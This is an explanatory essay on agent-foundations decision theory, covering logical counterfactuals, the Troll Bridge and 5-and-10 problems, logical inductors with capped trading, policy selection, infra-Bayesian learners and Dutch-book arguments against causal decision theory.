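The motivation is that the reasons one would have had for an action shouldn't affect what the action is worth. The post describes a clever professor who considers slashing his own car's tyres. He knows he wouldn't do this for no reason, so in any situation where he did it, it must have made sense, perhaps because he badly needed an excuse not to turn up somewhere. But that doesn't make it a good idea to slash his tyres now.

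A commenter agrees that the proposal works for the 5-and-10 problem but calls it "basically CDT" (causal decision theory) and doubts that it handles the harder problems that proof-based agents were designed for. This seems a little too strong. If the world program passes its input to the predictor as well as to the part where the agent acts, the predictor examines the altered agent, and the agent takes one box, whereas a causal decision theorist would still take two. The criticism does hold if the predictor has kept its own copy of the agent, because the alteration doesn't change that copy.

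The post also concedes that the agent fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that reads its code and cooperates only if doing so is what makes the agent cooperate. When the agent considers cooperating, it imagines giving this opponent a program that cooperates regardless. The opponent's cooperation would make no difference to such a program, so the opponent defects. It also defects against a program that always defects. The agent therefore expects defection either way, and defects. The author accepts this as a consequence of treating "I reliably choose this" and "I have committed myself to this in advance" as the same thing. In reply to the criticism, the author says that they only wanted to get extremely simple decisions right, and that they have an extension in mind for updateless decision theory.

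Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent with this flaw would notice it and rewrite itself, but only in part. If a causal agent is about to be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy, it will change its own code so that it cooperates, because the change will be copied too. Once the copy exists, the agent regards the copy's behaviour as independent of its own and sees no reason to change.

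They show how somebody could exploit this. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that would cost both sides at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. If it did, the researcher could predict this from the original code and wouldn't release the virus. But a causal agent thinks the researcher's copy will decide independently. If the copy would refuse, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, and if the copy would pay, the agent expects to be blackmailed anyway and would rather be free to pay. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and it pays.

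### Changing the function instead of the program

Functional decision theory is meant to deal with copies of the agent written in other languages. To evaluate an action, it supposes that the agent's decision function returns that action wherever the function runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators of different designs, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. When the agent imagines a different choice, it should change everything that depends on its decision function, as both calculators' answers depend on arithmetic, and leave coincidences unchanged.

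To make this precise, they borrow Judea Pearl's method for causal diagrams, in which one sets an item by hand, cuts the arrows leading into it, and updates only what lies further along. A causal decision theorist sets the physical action, which leaves the prediction in Newcomb's problem unchanged. Functional decision theory instead sets the output of the decision function, and both the action and the prediction lie further along from there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are

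- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

The predictor's model can be written in any language, as long as the diagram has an arrow from the function to the prediction. But the agent has to know where the arrows go. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any mathematical statement and adjusts the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which that statement is true. One could then ask, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They admit that it isn't clear how to define such an operation, so they require somebody to supply the diagram along with the problem. They call working out such diagrams from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. Pearl has explained how to do this for causes, but there is no comparable account for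 logical facts.

In Troll Bridge, the value of crossing depends on how the diagram is drawn. The arrow could run from PA's consistency to the agent's decision function, because what the function returns depends on what PA proves. Setting the function's output to "cross" then cuts the arrow, so PA is as likely to be consistent as before, and crossing is worth 10 − 20p. If the arrow runs the other way, crossing makes PA inconsistent and the bridge explodes. Most people would draw the first arrow, and those who think that the agent controls PA's consistency would draw the second. Functional decision theory accepts either diagram. A proof that two statements are equivalent doesn't determine which way the arrow runs.

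The agent can't avoid reasoning about impossible worlds by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is code replacement again. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the imagined choice, the agent has to imagine the predictor expecting that function to return something it doesn't return, and this is the impossible supposition the agent was trying to avoid.

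*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two differences between functional and causal decision theory. Functional decision theory chooses a decision rule rather than a single action, and it uses logical rather than physical dependence. In the paper's model of Newcomb's problem, choosing a rule is enough to make the agent take one box, because the rule physically affects the prediction. Logical dependence matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, and the paper concludes that the agent would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

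Such a theory might have to describe what the agent knows as well as the world, because the right diagram seems to depend partly on the agent's knowledge. The forum post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* describes two players who each choose A or B, and who get 10 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The first player is going to choose A. We tell the second player either "you will both make the same choice" or "the first player will choose A". Both statements are true, and the physical situation is otherwise identical. Yet the second player lets the first player's choice vary with their own after hearing the former, and holds it fixed after hearing the latter.

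Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. There is some reason for optimism, since people are fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them, and mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. But as far as mathematicians know, the conjecture might be false, whereas an agent that has worked out its own action has to reason about actions it knows it won't take. Philosophers have written a good deal about this harder case.

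### Are all counterpossibles true?

On the traditional view, an "if" statement with an impossible antecedent is always true. David Lewis held that "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the closest A-worlds, meaning the worlds most similar to ours where A holds. Lewis allowed only possible worlds, so if A is impossible, there are no A-worlds. The statement is then true whatever B is, because no A-world lacks B. Robert Stalnaker's theory gives the same result.

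That alone would not help an agent that knows its own code, because "if it took the $10, it would get 10" and "if it took the $10, it would get 0" would both be true, as they are with the weak "if" of arithmetic.

In *Counterpossibles, Consequence and Context*, Daniel Nolan argues that some counterpossibles are false. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes repeatedly tried to square the circle, which is mathematically impossible. It seems true that if he had succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America wouldn't have cared, and false that he would have been made King of England. To allow for this difference, Nolan keeps Lewis's rule but adds impossible worlds. The statement about the children is true because they don't care in the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle.

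Timothy Williamson, who defends the traditional view, thinks such examples stop being convincing when thought through. Suppose somebody answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7. We may want to deny that he would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of this kind lead to 0 being 1. So if he gave 0 right answers, he gave 1 right answer. People attribute an older joke of the same kind to Bertrand Russell or G. H. Hardy. If 2 + 2 were 5, then 1 would be 2, so Russell and the Pope, being two people, would be one person.

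### What connects a proof to a conditional

Williamson infers "if A were so, B would be so" from "B follows from A". Nolan has to explain why this inference seems so natural if it is sometimes wrong. He answers that the truth of a conditional depends on the context in which somebody says it.

Nolan calls one such context the logic classroom. A teacher who has just derived a conclusion from some premises will naturally say "so if we have these premises, we have this conclusion". In this context, the closest worlds are the ones that obey the laws of logic, and a valid argument does guarantee the matching conditional. (He assumes this for convenience, and notes that it may conflict with something he has argued elsewhere.) Other similarities to the actual world may hardly count. Suppose the premises are that all cats are mammals, some mammals are dogs, no cat is a dog, and every mammal is a cat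 or a dog. A student who answers that all dogs would then be mammals is mistaken, because this doesn't follow from the premises. Outside the classroom, we would agree with the student.

In other contexts, different things stay fixed. Nolan describes Avery, a mathematician who doesn't get tenure because he fails to prove an important conjecture. The conjecture is false, so nobody could have proved it. A senior colleague seems right to say "if he had proved it, he would have got tenure", and somebody who says he would have become president of the university is wrong. The colleague holds fixed how the university works and what its committees value, and lets the mathematics change. A logician who derives 1 = 0 from the conjecture and concludes that Avery would have been Pope isn't contradicting the colleague, because the logician is speaking in a different context.

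Another of Nolan's examples is a calculus that treats the same quantity as zero in some steps and as greater than zero in others. This is inconsistent, so in the logic classroom every answer would be right. But a student asked for the acceleration of a car whose speed after t seconds is 7t metres per second should answer 7, and will lose marks for answering 0 or 35. People used this kind of calculus for a long time and got correct results.

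An agent that respects entailment reasons about every decision as if it were doing a logic exercise, so once it has proved "A() = cross → U() = −10", it concludes that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Demski wants to reject that step, and some of his readers objected that this means ignoring a proof. On Nolan's account, one can accept the proof and still deny the counterfactual, just as one can accept a derivation of 1 = 0 from Avery's conjecture and deny that Avery would have been Pope if the conjecture had been true.

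Nolan also gives an ordinary example of reasoning like the agent's about the bridge. If he jumped from a third-floor window, he would be badly hurt. But he is careful and would jump only if there were safety equipment below, so in a conversation about how careful he is, one could say that if he jumped, he would be fine. Philosophers call this backtracking, because it works back from an event to what must have led up to it. The agent's reasoning has the same form: "I would cross only if PA were inconsistent, so if I crossed, PA would be inconsistent." Nolan says that it isn't safe for him to jump, and his reason is the first conditional, which doesn't backtrack. If the bridge is like the window, the agent should also ignore the backtracking conditional when it decides.

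### No way to compute the nearest impossible world

Nolan thinks that for any combination of statements that couldn't all be true together, there is an impossible world where exactly those statements are true. So in some impossible worlds the agent crosses and the bridge holds, in some the bridge explodes, and in others the agent crosses and becomes Pope. What the agent concludes about crossing therefore depends on how the worlds are ranked, and Nolan doesn't give a formula for that. He relies on readers to generalize from examples, and suspects that a full theory of how context affects these conditionals would be at least as complicated as a general theory of what people are trying to do when they talk to each other. That is reasonable for explaining how people use the word "if", but a program needs an explicit ranking.

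People who agree about the bridge can also rank the worlds differently in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes would get the agent an extra $1,000 if we hold fixed what is in the opaque box, but would lose it almost everything if we hold fixed the predictor's accuracy. Both seem like sensible things to hold fixed, and they correspond to causal and functional decision theory respectively. The theory of impossible worlds allows either answer, so it doesn't settle the dispute between the two decision theories.

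Some work is more specific. Nolan mentions an attempt by Bryson Brown and Graham Priest to describe how people can reason properly with the inconsistent calculus, but it covers only one body of mathematics. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) uses a kind of impossible-worlds structure in a formal model of decisions. Its agents need decisions defined for states of information that never occur, so the model adds "fake" states. But defining what somebody would decide in such a state is a different task from calculating the payoff of an impossible action.

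### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor doubts that a good account of logical counterfactuals is possible, because anyone who reasons for long enough about an incoherent world will reach a contradiction. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, she imagines a robot that learns that its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later it runs "A" and finds that "A" returns X. It still wants to say that it could have taken action Y. Taylor looks for a way to say this without supposing that "A" returns Y.

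One way is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can compare its actions using whatever implications it can prove at that point. Once it knows what it did, the implications about the other action are trivially true and have no further use. Taylor calls this counterfactual nonrealism and says that proof-based agents basically work like this. She once held the view but came to dislike its relativism. An agent that knows more will judge the implications differently, so it is hard for one agent to say whether another chose well. The view doesn't remove spurious proofs either. Taylor agrees that it probably needs a chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

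Taylor prefers instead to let the source code depend on the robot's policy, which maps everything it might observe to what it would do. If the robot had a policy of taking Y on learning that its code was "A", its code would have been something else, perhaps "B". That world is coherent because "B" does return Y. A proof that "A" returns X can't make Y look bad, since the robot wouldn't be running "A" if it took Y. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

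However, if the code had been different, its programmers must have had some reason to write it differently. Demski worries that reasoning this way could lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent has faced the 5-and-10 problem many times, and going left has always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world that produced an agent which goes right despite all this experience. In the most plausible such world, these problems might be extremely rare, and going right might be much more likely to pay 100 than 5, in which case the agent would go right.

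Demski gives a rough argument that this could keep happening. He imagines a series of possible selves, where the Nth has an exception in its code that makes it go right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. If one in ten of these selves lives in a world with enormous rewards, then probably one of those has N around 10. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, this self's exception applies, and the agent goes right in the hope of being that self. Demski says he is "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

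Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require an even stranger supposition, that a program for maximising the agent's payoff returns "go right". She says it is easier to imagine that the agent is maximising something else, or isn't a maximiser at all. She expects her approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat the sort of agent you are as a consequence of what you do. After this exchange, Demski finds the idea more plausible but still thinks it would run into his problem.

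Taylor also accepts that her proposal doesn't determine which other program the agent would have had. One commenter suggests a program exactly like "A" except that it returns Y in this situation, and Taylor agrees that this is one way to do it, which changes the code as little as possible. It is also almost the same construction as in *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*. It avoids Demski's strange worlds if one doesn't ask where the exception came from. But Taylor notes that inserting a special case is a "stupid" way to change one's mind, and that a troll could punish it:

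```
U(agent):
    if agent crosses because of an exception in its code: return -10
    if agent crosses:                                     return 10
    otherwise:                                            return 0
```

An agent that evaluates crossing by giving itself such an exception finds that crossing gets it −10, so it stays. It reaches this conclusion without Löb's theorem, whatever its initial beliefs. It would have got 10 if it had crossed because it compared the payoffs and found crossing better. To see this, it would have to imagine a version of itself that crosses for a good reason, and minimal changes to its code don't produce one.

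## Limiting how far a proof moves the agent's beliefs

Code replacement and impossible worlds change what the agent supposes when it considers crossing the bridge. One could also keep ordinary conditional expectations and weaken the effect of proofs on them. If an agent can see a proof that crossing is bad and still expect crossing to go well, the proof no longer stops it from crossing, and the circular argument fails.

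Demski published an early version of the Troll Bridge argument in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017). Paul Christiano, who had worked on the FairBot paper, didn't believe it. He asked what would happen in a logical inductor, the simulated betting market described earlier, if a trader with 90% of the initial money tried to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as the theorem prover proves something, the proof eliminates the trader immediately. He would have been surprised to get a very different result from an inductor whose prices move quickly towards 100% after a proof instead of jumping there, but he could see how the difference might block the argument.

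In *Passing Troll Bridge*, Diffractor (2018) found that whether an agent crosses in the Troll Bridge problem depends on how much a trader can bet on a statement after the prover has proved or disproved it.

### How a proof moves the prices

In Diffractor's version, the agent gets 0.5 for staying and 1 for crossing, but if it crosses because it is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. When it isn't exploring, the agent takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, so it crosses if it thinks crossing is more likely than not to succeed.

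*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave the original algorithm, which limits each trader's possible losses to a budget. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 wants to buy shares at 40 cents each in a statement that the prover hasn't proved or refuted. Every share could turn out to be worthless, so the trader can buy at most 2.5 of them. But once the prover has proved the statement, the shares can't lose money, so the budget no longer limits how many the trader can buy. Even a trader that started with very little can then order enough shares to outweigh all the traders on the other side.

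Let C(n) be the statement that if the agent crosses in round n, it gets 0. The budget rule supplies the link that Löb's theorem needs:

1. Suppose that the prover proves C(n) before the agent chooses in round n.
2. Some trader makes a huge bet on C(n), and its price rises to nearly 1.
3. The agent's expectation for crossing falls to nearly 0, so it crosses only if it is exploring.
4. If it crosses, the bridge therefore explodes, and C(n) is true.

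So the standard inductor also appears vulnerable to Troll Bridge, though Diffractor says this cautiously. The same budget rule undermines Garrabrant's example of the trader who never loses, which relied on that trader being richer than everyone else. Once somebody proves that taking the $10 pays 10, a trader with hardly any money can outbid the richer one. Diffractor concludes that Garrabrant's argument is invalid for the standard inductor, but suspects that one could make any given inductor settle on either note by choosing the order in which the prover finds theorems.

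### A cap on the number of shares

*Passing Troll Bridge* changes the budget rule so that it limits the number of shares as well as the possible loss. If a trader has budget b, and its past trades are worth w in the worst case that the prover hasn't yet ruled out, it can trade at most b + w shares in a round. A trader with $1 left can buy at most one share, even if a proof shows the purchase can't lose money.

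A rich trader can now hold a price in place despite a proof. Diffractor adds one called the enforcer, with a starting budget of X. It does nothing until the market's estimate for staying has settled to within 0.005 of 0.5. From then on, it buys contracts that pay $1 if the agent crosses successfully and that the market cancels if the agent stays. It starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents, and spends up to its limit if the price falls to 50.5 cents. (Strictly, it buys a separate contract for each of a series of payoff levels, and the average price of these contracts is the expected payoff.)

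As long as the enforcer can buy more shares than everyone else can sell, the price stays above 50.5 cents. The agent then expects more than 0.505 from crossing and at most 0.505 from staying, so it crosses whenever it isn't exploring.

Now suppose again that the prover proves C(n). The other traders would bet on it without limit, but the cap stops them. The enforcer keeps the price up, so the agent crosses and the bridge holds. C(n) is then false, so a sound prover can't have proved it. Diffractor explained to a reader that the agent would disbelieve a proof of an explosion if it saw one, which is why the proof never appears.

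### Whether the enforcer can go broke

The enforcer can hold the price only while it has enough money. Diffractor groups all the other traders into a single "supertrader" and shows that it can trade at most 7 shares at the start. This limit falls as the supertrader loses money to the enforcer and rises as it gains money.

The enforcer makes money on average. Suppose, as before, that the agent explores in 2% of rounds, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. In 98% of rounds it crosses deliberately, and the enforcer makes at least 49 cents on each share. In 1% it crosses to explore, and the enforcer loses at most 51 cents a share. In the remaining 1% it stays, and the market cancels the contracts. The average profit is at least 0.98 × 0.49 − 0.01 × 0.51, or about 47.5 cents a share.

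An unlucky run of explosions could still ruin the enforcer, so the proof needs a guarantee that this becomes very unlikely if X is large enough. Diffractor doesn't prove this, but is "extremely confident" that a player with the odds against them will probably never catch up with a much richer opponent. This is similar to the proven "gambler's ruin" result that such a player eventually goes broke.

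A standard inequality seems to be enough in the simplest case, where exploration is truly random and everyone learns each result before the next bets. The supertrader loses money on average with every bet and can't fall below zero, so the inequality gives it at most a 1 in K chance of ever multiplying its money by K. If X is 14,000, the supertrader would have to multiply its 7 by about 1,000 to match the enforcer, so the chance that it ever does is at most about 1 in 1,000. Late results complicate the argument, because money in unsettled bets reduces how much each side can trade.

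Diffractor's most important assumption is that the order of the prover's reports isn't biased towards explosions. This assumption is needed because results can arrive late. A prover could otherwise report explosions promptly and delay the news of most successful crossings, and the enforcer would run out of money even though nearly all its bets were good. An agent that sees its payoff right after each round easily satisfies this assumption. Diffractor also assumes that a payoff remains completely uncertain until the prover settles it, treats the inductor's pseudorandom exploration as truly random, and ignores small errors in how the market balances its trades.

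The capped market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders with reasonable computing time could exploit it. The price of a proved statement still approaches 1, but so slowly that a trader who placed rapidly growing bets on proved statements could make unlimited profits. Diffractor claims that every theorem in the original paper still holds. Nearly all the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proofs already keep their trades within the new limit, up to a constant, and the others can be rewritten to trade at most one share a round. The post sketches this argument but doesn't redo all the proofs.

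### An unprincipled exception?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes this kind of solution as reasoning logically "but with some looseness". He finds it interesting, but thinks it blocks the Troll Bridge argument by luck. If prices followed proofs more closely, the agent's beliefs would improve but its decisions would get much worse.

Suppose that a proved statement trades at 98 cents. Anyone who buys a share is certain to make 2 cents, so a market that prevents people from buying more shares denies them a certain profit. The loss may be small, but Demski sees no benefit that offsets it, at least if we judge beliefs only as beliefs. By every principle he knows for judging them, a tighter link between proof and belief is better. An agent that follows those principles everywhere except at the bridge makes what he calls an unprincipled exception.

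One possible reply is that the cap applies to every statement, not only those about bridges, and does little harm if all the original theorems survive. This makes the cap more acceptable but gives no reason to adopt it.

In the comments under Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, raises a more basic doubt about logical induction in general, rather than the cap. She asks why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades. She thinks standards for beliefs should be based on what helps the agent act well. By that standard, the tighter link isn't an improvement at the bridge, where it leaves the agent with 0.5 instead of 1. Demski says this makes sense to him and regards it as a weakness of his approach. He defends arguments about exploitation because they have so often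 led to properties that look attractive for other reasons.

However, the cap protects any rich trader, whether or not its bets are sensible. If an enforcer instead bets that crossing fails, the agent crosses only to explore, the bridge explodes each time, and the enforcer never loses. The cap also protects Garrabrant's dishonest trader from the small trader with a proof, so without exploration an agent could again avoid the $10 note forever.

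Whether the agent crosses therefore depends on which traders start with the money. This is still an improvement by Demski's test, because previously the agent refused to cross regardless of its initial beliefs. But the designer has to know in advance that the enforcer should bet on crossing. Diffractor calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right one not to use exploration at all.

### Not thinking the harmful thought

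The agent could also avoid a bad proof by stopping its search before finding it. The commenter who suggested this proposed that, at regular intervals, the agent consider an extra action, "stop thinking about this", and evaluate it like any other action. The agent might then notice that a line of thought was dangerous before reaching the dangerous conclusion.

Demski answers that ordinary evidential decision theory does not allow for such an action. An agent that conditions on its actions has to finish calculating its expectations before it can compare them, and the proposal interrupts that calculation. The designer would have to start with something that has beliefs at every stage of its thinking, such as a logical inductor. The timing problem described earlier would then return, because the harmful proof is short enough to be found early, while the agent's beliefs are still poor.

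The alternative was to let the agent find the proof and then restore its earlier beliefs. This requires a rule for which thoughts to discard. If the agent discarded every thought that lowered its expected payoff, it would ignore all bad news and delude itself. The commenter proposes that the agent choose its own rule, since it could work out that this one would serve it badly. A rule that discards only Troll Bridge proofs might do well. The commenter adds that an agent with such a rule might cross because it had avoided a certain line of thought rather than because the chicken rule had fired, so the original derivation would no longer hold as written.

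Demski doubts that an agent can really return to its earlier state. He thinks later reasoning contaminates a rolled-back state, because the agent can learn something from having gone down a different path. To prevent this, the decision to roll back could depend only on what the agent knew beforehand. But then the agent might as well have decided at that point to stop, which is the first proposal again.

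An agent that avoids or forgets the proof also ends up with expectations that don't respect entailment, so both proposals share the feature that the commenter had objected to in Demski's approach. Demski thinks his version has an advantage here because he doesn't regard the proof as evidence about what would happen if the agent crossed, so his agent has no reason to avoid or forget it.

### Choosing a policy early

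Demski's 2017 post gives a more precise way to act on early beliefs without giving up later ones. To make decision n, the agent first runs its logical inductor for only f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n, for example log n. It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after n steps and returns an action. The agent can still use everything it learns later, but its early beliefs determine how that information affects its action.

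This helps in problems where knowing too much is a disadvantage. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing time than the agent, so the agent can work out exactly what it predicted. An agent that knows the opaque box is full is tempted to take both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this and leaves the box empty. The early inductor doesn't yet know the prediction, but it can see that policies of taking one box are associated with full boxes, so it chooses such a policy. If f(n) is small enough, the predictor has time to work out this choice.

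Policy selection also takes the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem, because the agent learns by exploring what each policy earns. But Demski thinks it fails in Troll Bridge, based on an argument he credits mainly to Eisenstat and says he hasn't checked in detail. The payoffs are 10 for crossing, 5 for staying, and 0 for an explosion caused by exploration. The derivation is nearly the same as the earlier one for an exploring agent, except that the prover has to find the proof by step f(n). If n is large enough, the early inductor then takes the proof into account and chooses a policy that stays, so the agent crosses only to explore.

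A slower-growing f only delays the failure. If the inductor finds the proof after 1,000 steps and f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, the proof affects the agent's choice once n reaches about 10⁴³⁴. No real agent will make that many decisions, so in practice the proof never affects its choice. But the agent also has to choose all its policies using fewer than 1,000 steps of thought, which may not be enough to form sensible beliefs. If f stops growing, the agent may never see the proof, but its early beliefs never improve either. The derivation also assumes that the early inductor believes what the prover has proved, so Diffractor's cap could block it too.

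Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it works only if somebody chooses a suitable f, and it gives no guidance on choosing one. Richard Ngo, a reader, suggested letting an even earlier stage of the inductor decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that extra stages can help in particular cases, but that the very early stage may then make the silly decisions. He argues that no general method can remove the trade-off, because an agent can't know which information to ignore unless it has already thought about that information or gets lucky. Demski thinks an agent that commits too early may give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that commits too late may miss chances to cooperate.

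*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also suggests a different view of logical counterfactuals. Someone outside a decision problem can see it as a function that takes different agents as input, while the agent inside sees only one fixed situation. By going back to an early stage of its own thinking, the agent can recover something like the outside view using only ordinary conditioning. Each stage gives a slightly different function, and the post concludes that none of them is the correct one, though some have most of the properties we would want from a counterfactual.

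### Learners that don't keep track of proofs

If belief in proofs causes the trouble, perhaps an agent should learn without representing proofs. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy explains that she and her colleagues developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning, to analyse agents whose environment may not match any of their hypotheses. This matters for an agent that is part of its world, because it can't hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and other equally complicated agents.

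An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected payoff over the set and chooses the policy with the highest such value. With Diffractor's payoffs, suppose the agent assumes only that the probability of the bridge exploding is between 0 and q. The worst-case value of crossing is 1 − q, so the agent crosses if q is below one half. If q is 1, it stays because its hypothesis is so pessimistic, not because it has proved anything.

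Demski says that infra-Bayesian agents don't "respect logic" and that it isn't clear how to make them do so. By respecting logic, he means giving probability 1 to any statement with a short enough proof, or probability 0 to any statement with a short enough refutation. Kosoy asks for a simple problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski can't give one, and says he didn't mean to claim that one exists. He thinks it may be impossible to construct an interesting Troll Bridge for an agent that doesn't respect logic. The obvious version for such an agent has a troll that punishes only exploration, which Demski doesn't count as a real case.

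But this may only move the problem. Demski expects a highly capable learner to reason logically somewhere inside, even if its learning algorithm doesn't mention logic. The theory of the outer algorithm might not explain how that internal reasoning avoids the Troll Bridge argument. Kosoy's approach to reasoning about mathematics is to give the learner access to a computer. The learner can run programs and form hypotheses about their outputs, and its uncertainty about these outputs is entangled with its uncertainty about the world. She also mentions studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the family of logics that includes provability logic, but says she doesn't know what would result.

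Later work has tested infra-Bayesian agents on Newcomb's problem. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first working version of such an agent, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. Each distribution μ in the agent's set comes with a scale λ and a fixed amount b, and it values a payoff f at

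λ × (the expected value of f under μ) + b.

The agent uses the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds the payoff it expected from them to b, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would discard it. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan that looked best beforehand. Policy selection achieves the same consistency by fixing the policy early. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. It can do this without proving anything about its own program, so we can't infer from this result how an infra-Bayesian agent that did reason about proofs would treat the bridge.

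## Learning counterfactuals from experience

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved but gets its expectations about actions from another source, such as its record of what happened when it acted. By contrast, the beliefs of an agent with capped bets follow proofs only loosely.

The proposal grew out of Demski's disagreement with Eisenstat, who had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory. Eisenstat used the term broadly, for any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, whether physical, logical or of some other kind. Demski resisted the argument for a long time because he didn't see how anybody could find out which logical counterfactuals are correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think the theory had to answer that.

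Demski explains the idea by comparing it with probability. Someone inventing probability theory would get stuck if they began by asking which beliefs are objectively correct in each situation. Probability theory lets people hold very different beliefs, provided each person's beliefs are coherent. For example, their probabilities for A and not-A must add up to 1. On the subjective view of counterfactuals, an agent can likewise hold almost any opinion about what would happen if it took an action, as long as the opinion obeys a few rules.

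### The permissive version

The minimal version is permissive counterfactual decision theory. Its main rule is the axiom described earlier, that an agent must give up a claim about an action's result if it takes the action and gets a different result. Any further axioms must be weak enough that an agent can reasonably take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, including the value of what it would learn. It has no chicken rule and doesn't explore at random.

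Suppose such an agent has safely crossed many similar bridges and expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It now meets the original troll, who blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. Let C again be the statement that crossing leads to −10.

1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. The agent believes C, so its conditional expectation for crossing is −10.
3. No axiom says that its counterfactual expectation has to follow C. That expectation can stay at 10, in which case the agent crosses.
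4. The bridge then explodes only if PA is inconsistent, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 shows that it is.

Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and PA doesn't prove C if it is sound. Without a proof of C, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be close to 10.

The agent doesn't need a chicken rule, because its counterfactual expectations don't involve dividing by the probability of an action. It can be certain that it will take the $10 note and still expect 5 from the $5 note.

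Demski nevertheless rejects the permissive version. He thinks an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones will accept bets that are certain to lose money.

### A bet against causal reasoning

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Demski stated his argument more carefully in 2020. A small version of Newcomb's problem illustrates it, in which the predictor is perfect, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing.

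Suppose the agent reasons causally and hasn't yet worked out what it will do, so it gives each choice a probability of one half. It thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that its choice can't affect which. Its counterfactual expectations are therefore $5 for one box and $6 for both. Its conditional expectations are $10 for one box and $1 for both, because it knows the predictor is always right.

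Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a certificate for $1. If the agent takes both boxes, the certificate pays $6 minus whatever the agent finds in them. Otherwise it pays nothing. The agent believes it has a one-half chance of taking both boxes, and that if it does, it will find $1 and the certificate will pay $5. The certificate is therefore worth $2.50 to the agent, so it buys.

When the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for 50 cents. If the agent considers taking both boxes, it now reasons counterfactually and expects to find $6, so the certificate seems worthless. If it considers taking one box, the certificate really is worthless. The agent sells in either case and loses 50 cents on the certificate.

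The same trick works for any action a, provided that its counterfactual expectation c differs from its conditional expectation e. The certificate pays the difference between c and the actual payoff, in whichever direction the agent's conditional beliefs favour. Before the decision, the agent thinks that it is worth

P(a) × |c − e|.

During the decision the agent thinks the certificate is worthless, so the bookmaker can sell it for a small amount 2d and buy it back for d. The argument doesn't depend on where the counterfactual expectations come from, so it applies to logical counterfactuals as well as physical ones.

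*Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski's earlier version of the argument, notes that the loss is proportional to the action's probability, so an agent can have bigger disagreements about actions it is unlikely to take without losing more. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer reach a related conclusion in *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* (2021). In one of their scenarios, an agent that follows causal decision theory loses money on average in a single choice, and they extend this scenario into a Dutch book over several choices.

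### Does the agent really lose?

The bookmaker needs to know the two expectations and the probability of the action, all of which the agent also knows, but not what the agent will do. The argument assumes that the bets leave everything else unchanged, including how likely the agent is to take each action. A commenter doubts this, because buying a certificate that pays only if the agent takes both boxes could make the agent want to take both. Demski replies that Dutch-book arguments normally assume this, and that the stakes can be small enough not to sway the agent.

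Another possible objection is that the agent learns which action it is taking between the two offers. Demski answers that it has only considered an action, which isn't evidence that it will take it. Even if the agent had learned something, that wouldn't justify the loss. It can be reasonable to sell a ticket at a loss after bad news, but not to buy one knowing that you will sell it at a loss whatever the news is.

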